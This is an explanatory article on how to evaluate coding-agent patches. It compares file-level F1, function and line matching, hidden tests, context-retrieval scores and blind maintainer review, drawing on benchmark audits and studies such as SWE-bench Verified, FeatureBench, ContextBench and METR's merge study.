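Of all the patches for SWE-bench Verified, 59% passed. The pass rate was only 9 points higher among patches that edited every reference file, but 39 points lower among those that missed at least one. High recall is therefore only weak evidence that the code works, though low recall is often a sign that the change is incomplete or misplaced. An evaluator could reasonably inspect the patches with missing files first, but would still need to run the tests on the others.

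These percentages may not hold for newer agents, since the ones tested date from 2024 and 2025. They also may not hold for features, because most of the tasks are bug fixes in a single file, so missing a reference file usually means missing the only one. Difficulty probably also explains part of the link between missing files and failing, since a change to many files gives an agent more chances to miss one and is also harder to get right.

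Successful feature patches rarely miss a necessary file either. Liu and colleagues examined 457 successful runs on 100 RACE-Bench tasks and found that 92.3% covered every necessary file. The share is high partly because of how they define "necessary", since an agent that doesn't change a necessary file needs a different design to pass the tests.

Liu and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of missed files. TraeAgent often started editing as soon as it found one plausible file, so they made it search for all the candidate files first. On 16 tasks that it had failed after missing files, its average recall rose from 0.496 to 0.565, and it resolved four. It found every necessary file in only three of the 16, so it resolved at least one task without finding them all. With the extra step, it also failed some of ten tasks that it had previously solved, mainly because it got stuck while handling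 long text. They didn't rerun the 16 tasks without the extra step, so TraeAgent might have resolved some of the four on a second attempt anyway.

Failing to edit a needed file is probably more strongly linked to failure in refactoring tasks. Seventy tasks in *SWE Atlas* ask agents to reorganize code without changing what it does. Siegel (2026), in *SWE Atlas is Complete*, reports that success on these tasks "correlates strongly" with whether the agent edited every necessary file, but gives no coefficient. Raghavendra and colleagues found that stronger models covered all the reference files more often, although even the best model missed some on a meaningful share of tasks.

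A refactoring task often leaves little choice about which files to change. If an agent renames a function, it has to update every file that calls it. The scoring also ties passing to editing the right files, because a patch must meet a checklist as well as pass the tests. The checklist can require removing old definitions and unused imports, which means editing the files that contain them. If only the tests counted, every model would pass 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks, but the highest score with the checklist was 48.6%. A new feature usually leaves the agent more choice about which files to change, so low recall is likely to be a weaker sign of failure there.

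Even in refactoring, an agent can edit the right place and still fail because the code it writes there is wrong. One task in k6, a tool for testing how software performs under heavy use, requires a new method that runs a piece of code once and returns the saved result on later calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the method, but the method ran the code again on every call, a mistake that editing more files wouldn't have corrected. The model failed the same hidden test on all three attempts.

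A small experiment with Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, shows what kinds of incomplete change a file score can detect. In April 2026, an engineer gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine bug reports from the project, with three ways of searching the code and five minutes for each attempt. In the results, published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, each patch is compared with the developers' open pull request, and the choice of files is graded separately from the completeness of the fix. The experiment had only one grader and nine bugs, so its examples are more useful than its scores.

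The agents often found the right files but didn't make all the connected changes. In a Windows networking task, all three versions of the agent fixed the main fault but left out required changes in `proxier.go` and related code. That omission would lower a file score. In a task about mounting storage, the developers' fix passes an error back to the calling code, which then has to accept it. All three versions suppressed the error where it first occurred. An agent could edit the same files as that pull request and get an F1 of 1.00 while still handling the error in the wrong place.

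## What tests, finer comparisons and human review measure instead

File-level F1 doesn't show whether an agent made every necessary change inside the files it edited, or whether those changes work. To find out more, evaluators can run tests, compare smaller parts of the code, or ask maintainers to review the patch.

### Test results on features

Zhou and colleagues report two test scores for FeatureBench, whose features a program cut out of working repositories. One is the resolved rate. The other, the passed rate, is the average share of a task's fail-to-pass tests that pass. They published these results for all 200 tasks in February 2026:

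| Scaffold | Model | Passed rate | Resolved rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.1-Codex | 41.7% | 12.5% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.5% | 10.5% |
| OpenHands | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 30.1% | 4.5% |
| OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 24.6% | 3.5% |

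Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 74.4% of tasks on SWE-bench, so these features were much harder for it. In March 2026, the results table on Zhou and colleagues' project page still had only these seven entries. Newer models have since replaced all the models listed, and the figures describe agents at the end of 2025.

The passed rate gives partial credit, as F1 does, but only for code that behaves correctly, so an agent can't raise it by adding blank lines to the right files. A higher passed rate doesn't always mean more finished features. Claude Opus 4.5 in OpenHands had the highest passed rate but resolved four fewer tasks than GPT-5.1-Codex. Partial credit can also be uneven, because every test in a file fails if the file imports a function that doesn't exist.

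Tests can be quick to set up. Zhou and colleagues spent about three minutes per repository writing installation commands and automated the rest, but they used 24 widely downloaded Python packages, which are probably easier to install than most projects. Running the agents costs more. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used an average of 7.5 million input tokens per task. Scoring by F1 instead would not reduce this cost, because the agent would still have to write the patches.

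### Tests that reject correct solutions

Hidden tests often check details that the task never mentions. Reviewers for *WideSWE* revised the tests in 88 of its 120 tasks, half of which are features. In 87 tasks, they removed restrictions on how the agent writes the code, such as required names for private helper functions, fixed file paths or exact error messages. In 16, they removed checks for behavior that nobody had requested.

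In one task, the agent must make the machine-learning library TensorDict raise a `TypeError` when a user supplies an unsupported value. The original test also required the error message to contain "generator must be". The reviewers kept the check on the error type and removed the check on the message's wording.

Another task comes from the calendar in Nextcloud, a file-sharing and collaboration platform. Users wanted one default reminder for ordinary appointments and another for all-day events. The developers also added new preset reminder times, such as 45 minutes before an appointment, and a solution without these presets would have failed their tests. The reviewers removed the checks for the new presets but kept those for the two defaults.

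One person proposed each revision, and two others had to agree that it didn't weaken the required behavior. The revised tests still fail on the original code and pass with the developers' solution. These results show that the tests can detect a missing feature, but not that they accept every other correct implementation.

Even with the relaxed tests, the best of seven agent configurations, GPT-5.6-sol in Codex, resolved 43.3% of the features and 41.7% of the bug fixes. In 59% of its 69 failures, it had made substantive changes in every repository that needed them. In one of these failures, a task involving the error-tracking service Sentry required one program to send another a structured description of an error, but the agent made both programs use a plain text name. The agent's own tests also used the plain text name and passed, but the receiving program passed only one of six hidden fail-to-pass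 tests. A comparison of modified files could easily miss this error.

FeatureBench includes the required function signatures and import paths in the task description, which avoids many disputes over names. If agents were scored on which files they modified, however, the import paths would reveal part of the answer.

### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark in February because many of the tests were faulty and some of the solutions were in the models' training data.

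The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details and rejected other working solutions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description didn't mention.
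- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. The other 362 tasks probably have fewer faults that make correct solutions fail, since o3 solved them more reliably, but the audit didn't examine them.

In one faulty task, the agent must add support for Python type hints to Pylint's diagram tool. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so an agent that implements the feature under another name fails before any test runs. In a SymPy task, the developers' pull request fixed three issues, but the description covered only one, so agents often made the requested fix and then failed the tests for the other two.

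OpenAI checked for memorized solutions by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each of the three reproduced details of some reference patches. For a task from the astronomy library Astropy, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly named the file and function that the developers had changed and quoted a comment from the code. Memorization also undermines file-level F1, because a model that has memorized a file's path can name it without searching the repository.

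Memorized details can also help a model pass unfair tests. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced `edit_only` around that version.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of memorization there. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). A separate review, with five engineers for each flagged task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

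Some of the faults make agents look worse than they are. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task that asks for one space where the hidden test expects two. Others make agents look better than they are, because the tests check too little of the feature and accept incomplete work. The engineers most often identified this problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents. An evaluator can't correct for both kinds of fault by adding a fixed amount to every score.

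OpenAI did not recommend another benchmark in its place. It called for new ones that experienced software developers would write specifically to test models.

### Comparing functions and lines

A finer comparison checks whether the agent changed the same parts of each file as the developers did. *SWE-PolyBench* (Rashid, Bock and colleagues, 2025) compares patches by file and by syntax node, a unit of code such as a class or function. The benchmark has 2,110 tasks in Java, JavaScript, TypeScript and Python, and about 22% of them are feature requests.

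Finer comparisons parse each changed file into a tree of its classes and functions, then find the deepest node that contains each edit. If a patch changes the method `total` in the class `Report`, the path runs from the file through `Report` to `total`. Precision and recall compare the agent's set of paths with the reference set. If the agent edits a different method of `Report`, its file matches the reference but its path doesn't.

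This comparison can detect a needed function that the agent left unchanged, even if it edited something else in the same file. But the paths don't include the functions' contents, so an agent that adds a blank line to each of the right functions gets a perfect score. The comparison also adds little for tasks that change no function or class, such as edits to configuration files. Such tasks make up 12% of the benchmark and 31% of its TypeScript tasks.

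Comparing functions also penalizes more design choices than comparing files. If two developers both extend `money.py` but divide the work into differently named functions, their changes would match by file but not by function.

Even changing the right functions doesn't guarantee working code. In the results from April 2025, when the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Agentless had the best precision and recall for both files and nodes on the Python tasks, but it resolved 20.1% of them, compared with 24.1% for both SWE-agent and Aider. Rashid and colleagues conclude that finding the right code is mostly necessary for success but not sufficient.

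SWE-PolyBench excludes any pull request that creates a new file whose contents the tests check, because a correct solution might use a different file name. This exclusion makes the tests fairer but removes many features that require agents to decide where new code belongs.

*MemDev-Bench* goes down to individual edits. It measures how much of the reference patch the agent's patch matches by file, by the location of the edits, and by their content, which it calls file, line and edit recall. The main experiment used DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, most of which are bug fixes. On 68 tasks that the agent failed in all three runs without a memory system, the average scores were:

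| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| File recall | 74.2% |
| Line recall | 18.4% |
| Edit recall | 11.0% |
| Fail-to-pass tests passed | 18.1% |
| Pass-to-pass tests passed | 97.4% |
| Tasks resolved | 0% |

The agent usually found the right file but rarely edited the same lines as the developers. The large gap between file and line recall suggests that many failures happened after the file search, although some edits elsewhere in the file may have been reasonable.

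The experiment then gave the agent a record of earlier work on the same project, using six methods and three kinds of history. The share of fail-to-pass tests that the agent passed rose in all 18 combinations, to between 23% and 29%. File recall rose in only two, while line recall rose in 13 and edit recall in 16. An evaluator who looked only at file recall would have concluded that the history usually made the agent worse.

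Part of the improvement in test results is probably due to how the tasks were selected. The 68 tasks are those that failed in three runs without memory, and the same three runs are the baseline for the comparison. A fourth run without memory would probably have resolved a few of them too. Even so, the experiment shows that file recall and test results can move in opposite directions.

Edit recall would expose a patch of blank lines, since its contents wouldn't match the developers' edits. However, it also relies most heavily on the developers' exact solution. A small repair may have only one or two sensible forms, but an agent can write a new feature correctly while sharing hardly any lines with the developers' version.

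### Comparing what the agent read

To change code correctly, a programmer usually has to read more than the code that will change. *ContextBench* (2026) measures how well agents find the code they need to read. It has 1,136 tasks from existing benchmarks, in eight programming languages. For each task, software developers marked this code, which averaged 460 lines in four files.

They built each list as follows:

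1. A developer starts from the reference patch and traces the functions, classes and data that the changed code depends on.
2. GPT-5 receives only the marked code and tries several times to write a patch. If at least one attempt passes the tests, the marked code contains enough information.
3. A second developer removes anything unnecessary, and the two agree on a final version.

If none of GPT-5's patches pass, other developers repeat the tracing, and the group combines the results. The work took four months, much longer than it takes to read a list of modified files from Git.

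*ContextBench* records which code an agent opens and also asks it to list the code it considers essential before submitting a patch. It then computes precision, recall and F1 for files, for blocks such as functions and classes, and for lines. The table shows results for five agents running GPT-5 on a 500-task subset:

| Agent | File recall | File F1 | Line F1 | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | 0.717 | 0.403 | 0.231 | 51.2% |
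| SWE-agent | 0.726 | 0.544 | 0.208 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 0.733 | 0.463 | 0.130 | 49.0% |
| mini-SWE-Agent | 0.682 | 0.634 | 0.312 | 47.2% |
| Agentless | 0.609 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 45.2% |

Neither F1 score predicts which agent resolves the most tasks. Agentless had the highest line F1 and the lowest resolved rate. File recall matches the resolved rates somewhat better, since the three agents with the highest recall also resolved the most tasks. The resolved rates are only six points apart, so chance may have affected their order. Still, it makes sense that recall matters more than precision for reading, because opening an irrelevant file uses some tokens but doesn't damage the program.

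The measure can also distinguish between agents failing to find relevant code and finding it but not using it. All four models tested with mini-SWE-Agent found relevant code that they didn't use. On the benchmark's measure of this loss, GPT-5 scored 0.18 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.20, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 both scored about 0.43. A score based on modified files can't show whether an agent read the missing code.

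The developers started from the reference patch, but another solution might require reading different code. *ContextBench* tested this on 82 tasks with two equivalent patches each. The lists derived from the two patches had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.95, so the choice of patch made little difference. Equivalent patches are the easiest case, though. Two designs for a new feature could depend on different parts of the program, and the test didn't measure how much the lists would differ then.

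### What maintainers reject

Maintainers can judge, for example, whether code is readable and follows the project's conventions, which neither tests nor comparisons with a reference patch measure well. Latent Space, a podcast on AI engineering, reports that OpenAI's evaluation team wants future coding benchmarks to cover open-ended design decisions and maintainability, with reviews by people who know the subject.

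For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and the testing tool pytest to review 296 patches by AI models. The patches covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

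The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the developers' original patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers would accept for 34% of the tasks has an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still reject about half of the patches that passed the tests. Across all tasks, the share of patches that passed the tests was on average 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted share that maintainers would merge. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

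The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches. Some didn't fix the problem, some broke other code, and some were poorly written or ignored the project's standards. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many more patches passed the tests, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly changed. Most of the additional passing patches had code quality problems.

METR also checked whether the tests had rejected good work. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks and found a mergeable patch for only one. This result can be consistent with OpenAI's finding that at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty, because a strict test rejects good work only if an agent writes a good patch that violates it. With only 27 tasks, the true rate in METR's study could also be as high as 19%.

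The review was more lenient than usual in that METR removed leftover debugging files from the patches and told the maintainers not to require new tests. It was stricter in that the agents had only one attempt, while human contributors normally revise their work after comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable patches.

The tasks were also small, with developers' patches averaging about 17 changed lines, far fewer than most multi-file features need. An earlier METR study, from August 2025, used changes averaging over 500 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of that study's 18 issues, but none of the patches that METR's staff reviewed was ready to merge. The larger changes make this study more relevant to multi-file features, but it tested only one model, now old, on very few tasks. Neither study shows how often maintainers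 would accept current agents' work.

Human review is slow and expensive, and the 68% acceptance rate shows that a single reviewer's decision is also unreliable. On average, maintainers rated the developers' patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, which means many of the rejections were over small matters. An evaluator who asks for this rating as well as a decision can distinguish a patch that needs a better variable name from one that needs a new design.

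### One patch under each measure

Suppose users of the expense program want to mark some expenses as private so that reports leave them out. The developers make these changes:

- In `cli.py`, they add a private option to the function `add_expense`.
- In `storage.py`, they write a new function, `visible_records`, that returns only the expenses that aren't private.
- In `report.py`, they call it from both `monthly_report` and `yearly_report`.
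- In `docs/reports.md`, they explain the option.

An agent makes the same changes to the code but forgets the call in `yearly_report`, so private expenses still appear in the yearly report. It also leaves the manual unchanged. If the developers changed 40 lines of code and the missing call is one of them, the measures give these results:

| Measure | Result | Missing call | Missing documentation |
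|---|---|---|---|
| File-level F1, code only | 1.00 | Not detected | Not detected |
| File-level F1 with documentation | 0.86 | Not detected | Detected |
| F1 over functions | 0.86 | Detected | Not detected |
| Line recall, code only | 0.98 | Barely detected | Not detected |
| Tests of the monthly report | Resolved | Not detected | Not detected |
| Tests of both reports | Unresolved | Detected | Not detected |
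| Maintainer's review | Changes probably requested | Depends on the reviewer | Probably detected |

Comparing lines is less helpful than comparing functions here, because lines whose omission exposes private expenses count no more than any others. Recording what the agent read would show whether it had opened `yearly_report`. If it had, a better search tool probably wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

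The maintainer could also miss the forgotten call, because a pull request shows the lines that changed and `yearly_report` didn't change. A reviewer who reads only the diff might not look for the call unless they remember that the program has two reports.

### Choosing measures for a purpose

To compare search tools, an evaluator should give the same agent each tool in turn and measure recall over files and functions, with precision reported separately. Tests alone are a poor measure of a search tool because the result also depends on how well the agent writes code. If the tool is meant to find material to read, a list like the ones in *ContextBench* is more suitable than the list of modified files, though few teams have the resources to build one for a new set of projects. Running tests on some of the tasks is still useful for checking whether better searches lead to more working features.

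The resolved rate should be the main measure for comparing agents, provided that someone has checked the tests against the task descriptions. Precision and recall over files can then help explain the failures. Maintainers should also review a random sample of passing patches, without knowing which agent wrote each one and with some of the developers' own patches mixed in. If nearly every patch passes the tests, most of the remaining differences between the agents will show up only in this review.

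A team deciding whether to merge an agent's patch usually has no reference patch, because nobody has built the feature yet. Without one, the team can't compute file-level F1 or any of the finer comparisons. It needs tests of the requested behavior and a review by someone who knows the project. The reviewer should read the changed lines and also search for code that the patch should have changed but didn't.
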